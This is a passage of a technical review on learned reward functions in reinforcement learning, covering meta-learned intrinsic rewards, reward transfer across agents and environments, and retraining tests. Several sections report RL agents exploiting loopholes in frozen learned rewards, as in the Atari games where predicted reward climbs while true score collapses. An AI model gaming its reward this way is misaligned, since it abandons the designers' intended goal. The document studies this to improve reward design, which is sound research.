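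The reward network is therefore recurrent, meaning it has an internal memory that is updated at every step and lasts for the agent's entire life. Its input is the agent's whole history of observations, actions, task rewards and episode endings. The task rewards are essential because the agent trains only on the learned reward and has no other way to learn what the objects are worth. In Singh and colleagues' Foraging experiment, the designers supplied the relevant history, which was the time since the agent last took each action. Here, the network has to learn through training which parts of the history matter.

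Zheng and colleagues plotted the learned reward over one lifetime in which A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. In the first episode, the learned reward was highest for going to A. In the second, it was highest for C if the agent had already visited A, and for A if the agent had already visited C. From the third episode on, it was highest for A, which was worth more than C. It was always negative for going to B. The reward network's parameters are the same in every episode, and only its memory differs.

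### The four worlds

| World | What each agent must find or keep track of | Episodes per lifetime | Step limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | The location of an invisible goal | 200 | 100 |
| Random ABC | Whether A or C pays more | 50 | 10 |
| Key-Box | How to open boxes, and which box pays most | 5,000 | 100 |
| Non-stationary ABC | Whether A or C pays 1 at the moment | 1,000 | 10 |

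The researchers averaged their main comparison over 30 random seeds. Two of the baseline agents learned from the task reward, one maximizing episode return and the other lifetime return. A third added a bonus for rarely visited states to the task reward, and a fourth added a standard curiosity bonus based on how badly a model predicts the agent's next observation.

In Empty Rooms, the goal is on a random square in one of four rooms and stays there for the agent's whole life. Until agents found the goal, the learned reward sent them to squares they hadn't visited. After that, it rewarded going straight back to the goal. The general-purpose novelty and curiosity bonuses also got agents to explore, but they kept drawing agents away from the goal after it had been found, when further exploration was useless because there is only one goal.

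In Random ABC, agents with the learned reward performed almost as well as a hand-designed strategy that visits A, then C, then the better of the two for the remaining 48 episodes. Zheng and colleagues treat this strategy as an upper bound, although it isn't quite optimal. If A's reward is above 0.5, C's can't be higher, and skipping C in those lifetimes would add 0.125 to the average total.

In Key-Box, the three rewards are inside boxes, and the agent must pick up a key, which gives no reward, before it can open any box. The agent, key and boxes move to random squares before every episode, so there are more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally. The rule that boxes need a key holds in every lifetime, so the reward network can encode it permanently.

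In Non-stationary ABC, one of A and C gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1, and these rewards swap every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative for the agent's usual choice a few episodes before the swap. This made the agent's behaviour more random as the swap approached, and it recovered faster afterwards than the baseline agents did.

These comparisons show that a reward can store such knowledge, but they don't show that learning a reward is an efficient way to train an agent. The baseline agents start each lifetime with no prior knowledge, while the learned reward was trained on millions of steps of experience in the same kind of world.

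### Swapping the objective and removing the history

Zheng and colleagues changed two parts of the method to find out which parts mattered. They trained the reward for episode return instead of lifetime return, and they restricted the reward network's input to the current time step.

The full history was crucial in every world because a network without it can't detect whether the agent has already found the goal, tried A or reached episode 249.

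Training for lifetime return helped in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC. Zheng and colleagues don't list Empty Rooms among the worlds where it made a difference. They explain that agents in the other three must explore across several episodes, some of which end badly. Training for episode return penalizes a first visit to A that turns out to give a reward of −0.6, while training for lifetime return allows it as long as such visits are worthwhile on average.

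Empty Rooms has no such conflict, because the agent searches new squares both to find the goal in the current episode and to learn where it is for later ones. The agent also updates its policy every eight steps, so a reward for unvisited squares can affect its behaviour within the same episode of up to 100 steps. An episode-return objective therefore already favours searching. This explanation is inferred from the set-up and the researchers didn't test it, but it suggests that training for lifetime return should make a difference where an agent has to accept a worse episode now in exchange for better ones later.

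Rewards trained for lifetime return sometimes gave better results even when episode return was the measure. The Random ABC table shows how this can happen. An agent that explores scores lower for an episode or two and then averages 0.396 per episode instead of 0.25, so it has the higher episode return for nearly all of its life. Training for episode return gives each episode credit only for its own return, not for improving later ones. A score taken at the end of training, such as the one in *Eureka*, would also favour exploring. Zheng and colleagues mention the return of the final episode as another possible objective.

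The ablation's results are learning curves without summary figures, so it is hard to say how large the benefit was. All four worlds are small grids, and the designers built a reason to sacrifice some episodes into three of them.

The "lifetime" objective also covers much less than a long lifetime in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, task reward that arrives 1,000 steps from now counts for only 0.004% of its value. This does little harm in Random ABC, where the benefit of exploring comes after four episodes, or at most 40 steps. It also fits the behaviour in Non-stationary ABC, where the learned reward changed only a few episodes before the swap. But Singh and colleagues' Boxes agents opened empty boxes for 10,000 steps before any food appeared. At this discount, an agent would get practically no credit for opening boxes in the first 9,000 of those steps. The researchers could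 raise the discount factor, but then the lifetime value function would have to predict much further ahead.

### The 2018 version, with one task and one lifetime

The idea of differentiating through the agent's update came from an earlier method, LIRPG ("learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient"), which Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) introduced in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. LIRPG trains a single agent on a single task and changes the reward as the agent learns, without using fresh agents or a distribution of tasks.

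The agent trains on the task reward plus λ times the learned reward:

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{task}+\lambda\,\text{learned}}(\theta).$$

The reward parameters then follow the gradient of the task reward alone, through that one update:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{task}}=\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{task}}(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta\theta'.$$

In principle, the first factor on the right requires a new episode with the updated policy θ′. To save experience, LIRPG reuses the old episode and corrects for the mismatch by weighting each action according to how much more or less likely it has become. The calculation counts return only until the end of the episode and covers only one policy update. In Random ABC, such a method would push the agent towards C from the start.

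The 2018 experiments tested whether a reward learned this way can help soon enough to benefit the agent it is learned from. The researchers trained agents on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps with A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and ran each version five times per game. LIRPG scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than ten percent on nine. It also beat a simple bonus for staying alive on every game except *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*. The comparison somewhat favors LIRPG, because the researchers tried six values of λ and four of another setting and plotted the best results, while A2C kept its default settings.

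The tests on simulated robots are fairer in this respect, since the researchers didn't tune LIRPG for each robot. They made the tasks harder by giving the agent the accumulated task reward only at intervals, for example every 20 steps. Over ten runs of 1 million steps each, LIRPG did better than PPO for four of the five robots and worse for the fifth, the four-legged Ant. When the agent trained on the learned reward alone, it did about as well as with both rewards combined for three robots, worse for one and better for one. So the learned reward evidently contained much of the information in the task reward.

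These results can't show how good the final reward is on its own, because no new agent ever trained on it.

| | LIRPG (2018) | Zheng and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One | Many, drawn from a distribution |
| Lifetimes | One | Many, each with a fresh policy |
| Return that trains the reward | Episode | Lifetime |
| Agent learns from | Task reward plus learned reward | Learned reward only |
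| Input to the reward | Current observation and action | Everything since the start of the lifetime |
| Policy updates the gradient passes through | 1 | 5, plus a prediction of the rest |

### When no task reward arrives

Both methods multiply their gradient by the task reward that the agent went on to receive. If the agent never receives any, the gradient is zero and the reward network learns nothing. The 2020 method is less likely to fail this way than LIRPG, which has only one agent, because it uses many lifetimes and an agent that finds reward by chance in one of them can produce a nonzero gradient.

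Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, criticizes LIRPG on these grounds and proposes ExploRS, which adds a bonus for rarely visited states:

$$\hat R(s,a)=R^{\text{task}}(s,a)+R_\phi(s,a)+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{N(s)}}.$$

R_φ is the learned reward and N(s) is roughly the number of visits so far to states like s. The bonus gets the agent to its first task reward, after which R_φ can be trained on the task rewards the agent finds. Like LIRPG, ExploRS works within a single lifetime and never resets the policy.

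For a simplified learner in a corridor, Devidze proves how much each part contributes. The agent starts n₁ squares from a goal on its right, with n₂ useless squares on its left. The proof gives the number of steps it needs to learn the best policy, and the last column fills in n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40:

| Added to the task reward | Steps needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At least 2^(n₁−1) on average | 524,288 |
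| Learned reward only | At least 2^(n₁−1) on average | 524,288 |
| Bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | At most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | 62 |

Used alone, the learned reward has the same exponential lower bound as no help, because the agent must reach the goal by chance before there is anything to learn. Once the bonus has led the agent to the goal, the learned reward cuts the remaining work by a factor of 20.

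The combination also did better than either part alone over 20 runs in a corridor of the same size. In versions of the corridor with a decoy on the left that gave a reward of 0.01, methods that relied on a learned reward without the bonus could fail or learn a poor policy. Devidze's "LIRPG" baseline is a substitute that doesn't compute the original meta-gradients, so these runs are weak evidence about LIRPG itself, though the argument about zero gradients doesn't depend on them.

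An earlier chapter of the same thesis scores rewards over an even shorter horizon. A teacher picks the reward that will make the learner's policy best after a *single* update, then watches the learner and picks again. This is no more short-sighted than LIRPG, because the score already includes each action's long-run consequences. The teacher knows a good policy for the task and scores each action by its *advantage*, which is how much more task reward it leads to in the long run than the good policy's usual choice. Zheng and colleagues use the lifetime value function for a similar purpose, but they have to learn it.

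Rewards that change while the agent learns from them raise another problem, because the agent's target keeps changing. Devidze names instability as a possible drawback of adaptive rewards, and Bahrpeyma lists as unresolved how the speed of a reward's adaptation relates to the learner's stability.

### Telling the learner how long it has left

How much an agent should explore depends on how much time remains. In Random ABC, trying both objects is a mistake with three episodes left and clearly right with ten. Zheng and colleagues' reward network can count past episodes from its history, but its input doesn't include when the lifetime will end. If it has trained only on lifetimes of 50 episodes, it will lead an agent to explore even if that agent has only three episodes.

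*Update rules*, the formulas by which agents adjust their policies, have the same problem when they are learned from data. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) addresses this by adding two inputs to an existing learned rule. The first is n/N, the fraction of the agent's lifetime that has passed, where n is the number of steps taken and N is the planned total. The second is log N, which indicates the lifetime's length. The rule can then treat experience differently depending on both. The same inputs would suit a reward network.

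One could also pay agents directly for improving from one episode to the next. *MAGE* (2026), which trains language-model agents over several attempts at a task, does this without learning a reward function. Each attempt earns the difference between its score and the previous one:

$$\mathcal{R}_n=R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1}),\qquad R(\tau_0)=0.$$

When the reward for each attempt is its improvement over the previous one, scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These add up to the last score, 0.9, because the earlier scores cancel. An agent that scores 0.9 on all three attempts also gets 0.9 in total, although its lifetime return is 2.7 and the first agent's is 1.6. A plain sum of improvements therefore measures final performance. *MAGE*, however, credits each action with discounted rewards from later attempts as well, so the timing of an improvement still matters.

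### Learning the update rule instead of the reward

In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had also worked on the 2020 study, applied the meta-gradient to a larger part of the agent. Their system, DiscoRL, leaves the task reward unchanged but uses a neural network instead of a formula to turn the agent's experience into policy updates. The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance, and the network determines what the agents should learn to predict.

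To train this network, the researchers ran hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment and all using the same rule. They estimated how well the agents performed and followed the meta-gradient to improve the rule. They then tested the rule much as one would test a learned reward, by training new agents with it in environments they had not used to discover it.

The first version of DiscoRL was trained on 57 Atari games and tested on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of environments not used in its training. For a second version, the researchers added those two collections to the training set, and they tested both versions on *Crafter*, *NetHack* and *Sokoban*. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL matched or outperformed the best existing algorithms, and it improved as the number and variety of training environments grew. It also worked for agents with far more parameters and data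 than those used to discover it.

A learned update rule can make agents explore more or learn faster even when their reward is unchanged. If a new agent uses both a learned update rule and a learned reward, its lifetime return therefore measures their combined effect.

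## Giving a learned reward to a different kind of agent

When Zheng and colleagues tested a finished reward on new agents, those agents had the same four moves and the same update formula as the agents in training. A reward could pass such a test by suiting only that one kind of learner. A substitution test freezes the reward, changes the learner or the environment, and measures whether the reward still helps. The right comparison is with the same new learner on the task reward, because the change may also make the task itself easier or harder. If S_{A,E}(r) is the average score of agents of type A that learn from reward r in environment E, then after a change to A′ and E′ the gain is

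$$\Delta = S_{A',E'}(r_{\text{learned}}) - S_{A',E'}(r_{\text{task}}).$$

### Reversed moves, diagonal moves and Q-learning

Zheng and colleagues tried three substitutions in Random ABC, the small room with three objects of unknown value. They had trained the reward with actor-critic agents, which follow the policy gradient and also learn to predict their return, which steadies the updates. The new agents differed in one respect each:

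- **Reversed moves.** The command for left moves the agent right, the command for up moves it down, and vice versa.
- **Diagonal moves.** The agent has four extra actions that move it diagonally.
- **Q-learning.** The agent has the original moves but learns by Q-learning.

The reward was useful to all three, though the learning curves again come without figures for how much of the benefit survived each change.

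Reversing the moves tests only whether the reward network had come to depend on the commands. A new agent starts with random parameters and doesn't know what any command does, so if the reward ignores the commands, the agent faces the same learning problem as before. Such dependence was possible because the network's input includes the agent's actions, and the command "up" had always moved the agent up during training. Zheng and colleagues attribute the success to the network rewarding changes of state instead of actions. A reward for getting closer to object A still works after the reversal, whereas a reward for the command "up" would send agents down.

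The other two changes are harder tests of the reward. Diagonal moves double the number of actions and produce transitions that the reward network was never trained on. With Q-learning, the reward affects the agent through a different update. The meta-gradient had passed only through policy-gradient updates, so nothing in training favoured rewards that suit a Q-learner.

### Knowing what to do and knowing how to do it

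Zheng and colleagues describe a reward as knowledge of *what* an agent should do and a policy as knowledge of *how* to do it. To compare the two, they also trained two methods that pass on a policy. MAML learns initial policy parameters that need only a few updates to suit a new task. RL² trains a policy with a memory that lasts the whole lifetime, so the policy can use that memory to adapt to a new task.

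| | Original moves | Reversed moves | Diagonal moves added | Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Slow start, then close to RL² | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| RL² | Best | Poor | Can't be applied | Can't be applied |
| MAML | Good start, but worse than the learned reward overall | Poor | Can't be applied | Can't be applied |

With the original moves, RL² did better than an agent trained with the learned reward. RL² started with a policy that could already move around the room, whereas the other agent started with random moves and had to learn everything. The gap closed later, so their scores would be similar on final performance, but RL² scores higher on lifetime return.

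When moves are reversed, that head start becomes a disadvantage. If a policy chooses between two actions and picks one with probability p, its average policy-gradient update is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an untrained policy with p = 0.5, but about 0.01 for one that picks the wrong action 99% of the time, so the experienced policy's first corrections are about 25 times smaller. This applies to MAML, which adapts by gradient updates. RL² adapts through its memory, but none of its training tasks had reversed moves. It might have adapted if some had, but the researchers didn't test this.

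A reward takes effect more slowly than a policy, but it leaves the new agent free to work out its own way of acting. Zheng and colleagues don't argue that rewards are a better place to store knowledge than policies.

The three swaps show that this reward isn't tied to one learner, but not that it describes the designer's goal. In Non-stationary ABC, the same method produced a reward that turned negative for the best object a few episodes before the values swapped. That helps the agent learn, but it would be an inaccurate description of what the designer wanted at that moment. A reward for the wrong goal can also transfer well. For example, a reward that teaches one cyclist to ride in circles could teach the same thing to a cyclist with a different learning algorithm.

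### When the environment changes

Learned rewards are more fragile when the environment itself changes. In an invented task, button 1 opens a room with a prize worth 1 and button 2 opens an empty room. An expert always presses button 1. Two different rewards explain this behaviour equally well:

- The *room reward* pays 1 in the prize room.
- The *button reward* charges 1 for pressing button 2 and pays nothing anywhere else.

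If someone then swaps the wires, an agent that learns from the room reward will press button 2 and get the prize, while one that learns from the button reward will keep pressing button 1 and get nothing.

In the original wiring, the button reward is just a shaped version of the room reward. Give the start and the prize room a potential of 1 and the empty room 0, with no discounting. Button 1 then earns 1 − 1 = 0, button 2 earns 0 − 1 = −1, and the prize earns 1 − 1 = 0. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write such a reward as

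$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s),$$

where T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to in the *training* environment. The old wiring is now part of the reward. If the shaping term used the room that the agent actually enters, it would adjust to the new wiring and the agent would choose correctly. This is also why it helps that Zheng and colleagues' network rewards state changes.

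Fu and colleagues designed a method called AIRL to recover the equivalent of the room reward from demonstrations. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and builds the classifier around the function

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The reward to keep is g, while h is meant to absorb any shaping. The agent learns to behave in ways the classifier mistakes for the expert's, the researchers retrain the classifier on the agent's new behaviour, and these two steps repeat. Afterwards, the researchers keep g and use it to train a new policy in the altered environment. They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the training environment's states are sufficiently connected, a state-only reward recovered this way is correct up to a constant, and therefore works under any dynamics.

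They tested this in two altered environments. In a maze, the agent had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the other test, the demonstrations came from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, and the new agent had to control an ant with two shrunken, disabled front legs. Fu and colleagues report these mean scores over five runs, where higher is better:

| What carries over to the altered environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
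|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy that imitates the expert (GAIL) | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The disabled ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% of what it did with the true reward. When the reward could also depend on actions, agents trained on it did about as badly as a copied policy.

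Restricting a reward to states can lower performance. On an unaltered half-cheetah, a running robot, agents scored 892 with a state-only AIRL reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) cites three later studies in which AIRL transferred poorly. It attributes this to the learning algorithm and recommends PPO for learning the reward and SAC, which reuses old experience, for training the new agent. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests this combination on the disabled ant and on one with legs twice as long, and finds that a reward learned with SAC doesn't fully separate the goal from the dynamics. So the algorithm used to learn a reward can affect it, even if the reward depends only on the state.

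### Rewards that rely on accidental features

A reward that depends only on states can still respond to the wrong feature of them. *GIFT* (2026), a study of robot rewards, gives the example of a person showing a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, although the person meant it to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage.

The same thing happens with language. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that learned to pick the odd one out from five foods. If four are always fruits, picking the one that isn't a fruit always works. But that rule can't separate a cake from four vegetables, because none of the five is a fruit. On new food groups, the reward model often did no better than random guessing, which is right 20% of the time.

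In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for such rules inside reward networks. They trained each network directly on the true reward, which made the learning problem easy. In a grid world, that reward was 1 when the agent covered a goal block and 0 otherwise. The agent hides the block by standing on it, and the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. Its output was close to 1 when they removed the block from the image, and close to 0 when they added a second block and put the agent on one of the two.

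Yet new agents trained on this reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward was around 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so agents still got more reward for reaching a goal than for staying away. To find a case where the learned reward would fail badly, Michaud and colleagues had to imagine a world with an object that deletes all the goal blocks. An agent there would learn to seek out that object and would never earn any task reward.

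They found another accidental feature in the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the network mostly watched the score display. In *Breakout*, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the network watched the ball. The researchers then hid the score and trained new agents:

| Game | Score display | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | Visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
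| *Seaquest* | Hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |
| *Breakout* | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| *Breakout* | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |

Hiding the score made the *Seaquest* reward much noisier and left the *Breakout* reward unchanged. But relative to agents with the true reward, the *Seaquest* agents did better than before and the *Breakout* agents slightly worse. The true-reward column shows that the learned reward isn't to blame for the whole drop from 712 to 540, since agents with the true reward lost even more. The figures have no error bars, so the differences between the ratios may be noise.

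### Demonstrations from several environments

Another option is to collect demonstrations in more than one environment instead of restricting the reward to states. If an expert presses button 1 before the wires are swapped and button 2 afterwards, the demonstrations rule out the button reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that experts in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover a reward that transfers to any dynamics. It also gives conditions under which one expert is enough for small changes to the dynamics.

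Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this to a broad test. They generated small random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, which shared a true reward r_E but had different dynamics. A learner saw 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten worlds. The researchers then computed the best policy for the learned reward r in each of 1,000 new worlds and recorded the worst regret:

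$$\max_P\Big[V_P^{*}(r_E) - V_P^{\pi_P(r)}(r_E)\Big].$$

V*_P(r_E) is the best value that any policy can achieve in world P, and the other term is the value of the policy computed from r. Both include a bonus for varied actions. The table gives averages over 20 runs, multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

| What the learner used | Training worlds all about equally different | Training worlds unevenly different |
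|---|---|---|
| Reward from the most informative worlds | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward from all ten worlds in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy from one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in one world did worse than copying the expert's behaviour there. Knowing "what to do" transfers better than knowing "how to do it" only if the learner has identified what to do, and these rewards could depend on actions as well as states.

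More demonstrations can't always fix this. Villin and colleagues prove a two-part bound on the regret in a new world. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, while the other depends on aspects of the reward that none of the training worlds reveal. If walls block a goal in every training maze, for example, no number of demonstrations will show how much that goal is worth. Even so, their method often chose unsolvable mazes. With every goal out of reach, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the other squares were worth the same.

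These worlds are tiny, and the theory assumes that the expert acts optimally. Errors in a learned reward carry over to the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual two-step approach, which estimates the reward first and then the new policy, passes on small errors in direct proportion. Solving both problems together removes this first-order effect, and experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the paper's theory. But the joint method needs data from the new environment while it estimates the reward, so it no longer tests a finished reward on its own.

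For robots that work from camera images, some researchers check only whether the reward's output still makes sense in a new setting. *Robometer* (2026) includes a test on 976 recordings of six kinds of body, including human hands. Three of the six kinds were absent from its training data. *RoboScape-R* (2025) shows why such checks can't replace training an agent. In a new scene, both a rule-based reward that reads the simulator's physical state and a reward from a learned world model still tracked a successful attempt correctly. But in the paper's examples, only the policy trained with the world-model reward completed the task there.

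## Freezing a reward and training a new agent from scratch

A new agent trained on a learned reward can perform poorly even when the environment and the learning algorithm stay the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues call the agent that trains alongside a reward the *sampler*. The *retraining test* freezes the finished reward, trains a new agent on it from scratch, and scores that agent, the *relearner*, by the task reward.

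### Learning a reward while an agent trains

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern for most later work. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment and updates its policy to collect more of the predicted reward r̂.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
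3. The computer refits the reward network r̂ to all the choices so far.

The fit treats the person's choice as a matter of probability. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips, the predicted chance that the person picks the first is

$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

If two clips have total rewards of 3 and 1, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 88%. Totals of 103 and 101 give the same probability because only the difference between clips counts, so the comparisons provide no information about behaviour that never appears in a clip.

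With 700 comparisons, agents controlling simulated robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. But those agents were samplers, which learn from a long series of rewards, each a little different from the one before. A relearner learns only from the last reward in that series.

Suppose an agent has to climb ten stairs. The early clips show it near the bottom, and it learns to go up from the early rewards. Once it spends its time near the top, most new comparisons are between the ninth stair and the tenth. The final reward may rank those two correctly but be useless on the lower stairs. This doesn't hurt the original agent, which is already past them, but a new agent trained from scratch on the final reward starts at the bottom and may never learn to climb.

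In the extreme case, the final reward contains no information. GAIL, the imitation method from the previous section, resembles AIRL in rewarding an agent when a classifier mistakes its behavior for the expert's. Fu and colleagues point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the best classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere. A new agent would learn nothing from that classifier.

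### More training for the sampler, worse results for the relearner

McKinney and colleagues ran the retraining test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The task reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A program replaced the human judge and sampled its choices from the probabilities that the formula above gives for the task reward.

Each reward-learning run had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons in total. Only the sampler's training budget varied, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each budget, the researchers did ten reward-learning runs, froze the ten rewards, and trained five relearners on each, using the same algorithm and settings as the sampler.

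Samplers with larger budgets collected more task reward, but the relearners trained on their learned rewards collected less. Anyone who chose between these rewards by the samplers' performance would have picked the worst ones. The researchers report this as learning curves with 90% confidence bands and don't give summary figures for the size of the drop.

Fifty relearners per budget are not fifty independent tests of the method, because they share ten rewards. If σ_R is the standard deviation between rewards and σ_A the standard deviation between agents trained on the same reward, the variance of the overall average is

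$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{10}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{50}.$$

Training more agents on each reward shrinks only the second term, so evaluating a reward-learning method requires several separately learned rewards as well as several agents.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons were too concentrated on good behaviour. Each round has about 40 comparisons whatever the budget, but the sampler trains for 20,000 steps per round with the smallest budget and 160,000 with the largest. If a sampler needed 500,000 steps to learn to run well (an invented figure), the low-budget sampler would take 25 rounds to get there, so 1,000 comparisons would show poor or middling running. The high-budget sampler would take just over three rounds, so only about 125 would. Nearly all the others would be between two good runs, and the reward network would learn little about how to get from falling over to running.

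Example datasets fit this explanation. The clips from an 8-million-step run cluster at high task reward, while those from a 1-million-step run cover the whole range more evenly. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers didn't test it by keeping the budget fixed and changing the mix of clips.

The HalfCheetah rewards apparently had too little data on bad play, but a reward can also have too little on good play. Christiano and colleagues fitted one only to comparisons from the beginning of training, when the agent still played badly. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and so played endless volleys.

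The budget effect didn't appear in a much simpler world, a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner. The relearners did slightly better there than their samplers. With extra sampler training, the learned reward moved further from the true one according to EPIC, a measure that compares two reward functions directly, but the relearners' performance didn't change significantly.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler in such a small world either finds the best policy for the current reward, in which case a relearner can only match it, or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether. Another possible reason is that, in the grid worlds, the researchers computed the relearner's policy directly from the reward instead of training an agent by trial and error. Computing the policy skips the early stage of training, so it doesn't matter if the reward gives no guidance at that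 stage.

### One wrong square is enough

A computed policy can still fail if the reward is too high in the wrong place. The "stay inside" world is a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a gap two squares wide. The agent gets task reward for staying in the inside half. Samplers mostly stay there too, so few clips show the outside half.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, once with a single reward network and once with the average of five. The samplers did about equally well either way. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and got close to zero. With the average of five, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

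The single networks failed because nothing in the data constrained their output for unvisited squares. Each network receives every square as a separate input, so what it learns about one square may not carry over to the next. Some unvisited squares end up with a higher score than any visited square. If the sampler had reached such a square, the next comparisons would have lowered its score. A relearner trained on a frozen reward gets no such correction. It goes to the highest-scoring square it can find and stays there, so one wrongly scored square can ruin its policy.

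Averaging helps because different networks tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 200 unvisited squares have independent, normally distributed scores, and the best inside square is 2.7 standard deviations above their mean. With one network, there is about an even chance that some unvisited square scores higher. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, so the inside square is now about six standard deviations above the mean, and the chance falls below one in a million. Real networks trained on overlapping data share some mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove those.

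A low average error on the training data does not prevent this. If a square accounts for one step in 10,000 of the data, a reward that is too high by 20 there adds only 0.002 to the average error. An agent that moves to the square and stays there gets the extra 20 on every step. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term error-regret mismatch for cases where the reward model has a low error on its data, yet the policy trained on it earns much less task reward than the best policy. They attribute such mismatches mainly to the policy visiting different states as it improves.

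### Loopholes in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a retraining test on nine video games. The original agents started from human demonstrations and then trained for 50 million steps, with a reward learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of their behavior. In most experiments, a program made these comparisons using the game score. For each game, the researchers froze the reward from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

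The new agent never did significantly better than the sampler, even though its reward was fully trained from the first step, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In the training curves that Ibarz and colleagues show for three games, the predicted reward climbs while the true score collapses. The agents had found loopholes, meaning behaviour that the reward network overrates.

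On the sampler's own play, rewards learned from these program-made comparisons followed the true score reasonably well over stretches of 1,000 steps in most games, but less accurately over stretches of 25. Ibarz and colleagues think this imprecise timing made some of the rewards exploitable. For example, if the learned reward comes just before the agent picks up a key, the agent could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away.

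The researchers found persistent exploitation only when the reward was frozen. While comparisons continue, a loophole appears in the clips once the agent uses it often, and the judge can mark it as bad. These results come from one reward per game, which the researchers chose by the sampler's score, and the HalfCheetah results suggest that this is a poor way to choose a reward.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

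Most current methods that learn a reward from an expert's demonstrations also update the reward and the policy in turns, a little at a time. Early methods trained a policy to convergence for every new version of the reward, so a learner had to be able to train on each version before the next one replaced it. This took too much computation with neural networks.

*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) tested one such method on a robot arm that had to reach a target while part of it moved at a set speed. The agents were given the reward for reaching the target, so only the speed reward had to be learned from 60,000 expert trajectories. The sampler learned to move at the right speed, but a new agent trained on the final reward did not, even with the same task and target. Every agent reached the target 100% of the time, so the success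 rate alone would have hidden the failure. To fix this, Glazer and colleagues learn the speed reward on many tasks at once, so that it can't rely on features of a single task.

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, found that new agents did badly on rewards learned from 100 demonstrations, again in the original environment. For a four-legged robot, the task reward they collected was negative, and for three other robots, learning stalled well below the expert's level. The researchers then changed how they trained the reward:

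- They kept the trajectories from all earlier versions of the sampler instead of using only the latest ones.
- They trained five reward networks, each with its own sampler, and averaged the outputs.
- They occasionally reset a sampler to fresh parameters, less and less often as training went on.

New agents did significantly better when trained on the resulting rewards. Resetting the sampler puts the behaviour of agents early in training back into the data, which the HalfCheetah rewards seemed to lack. However, the main comparison tests the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the resets contributed.

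### Repaired rewards and longer training

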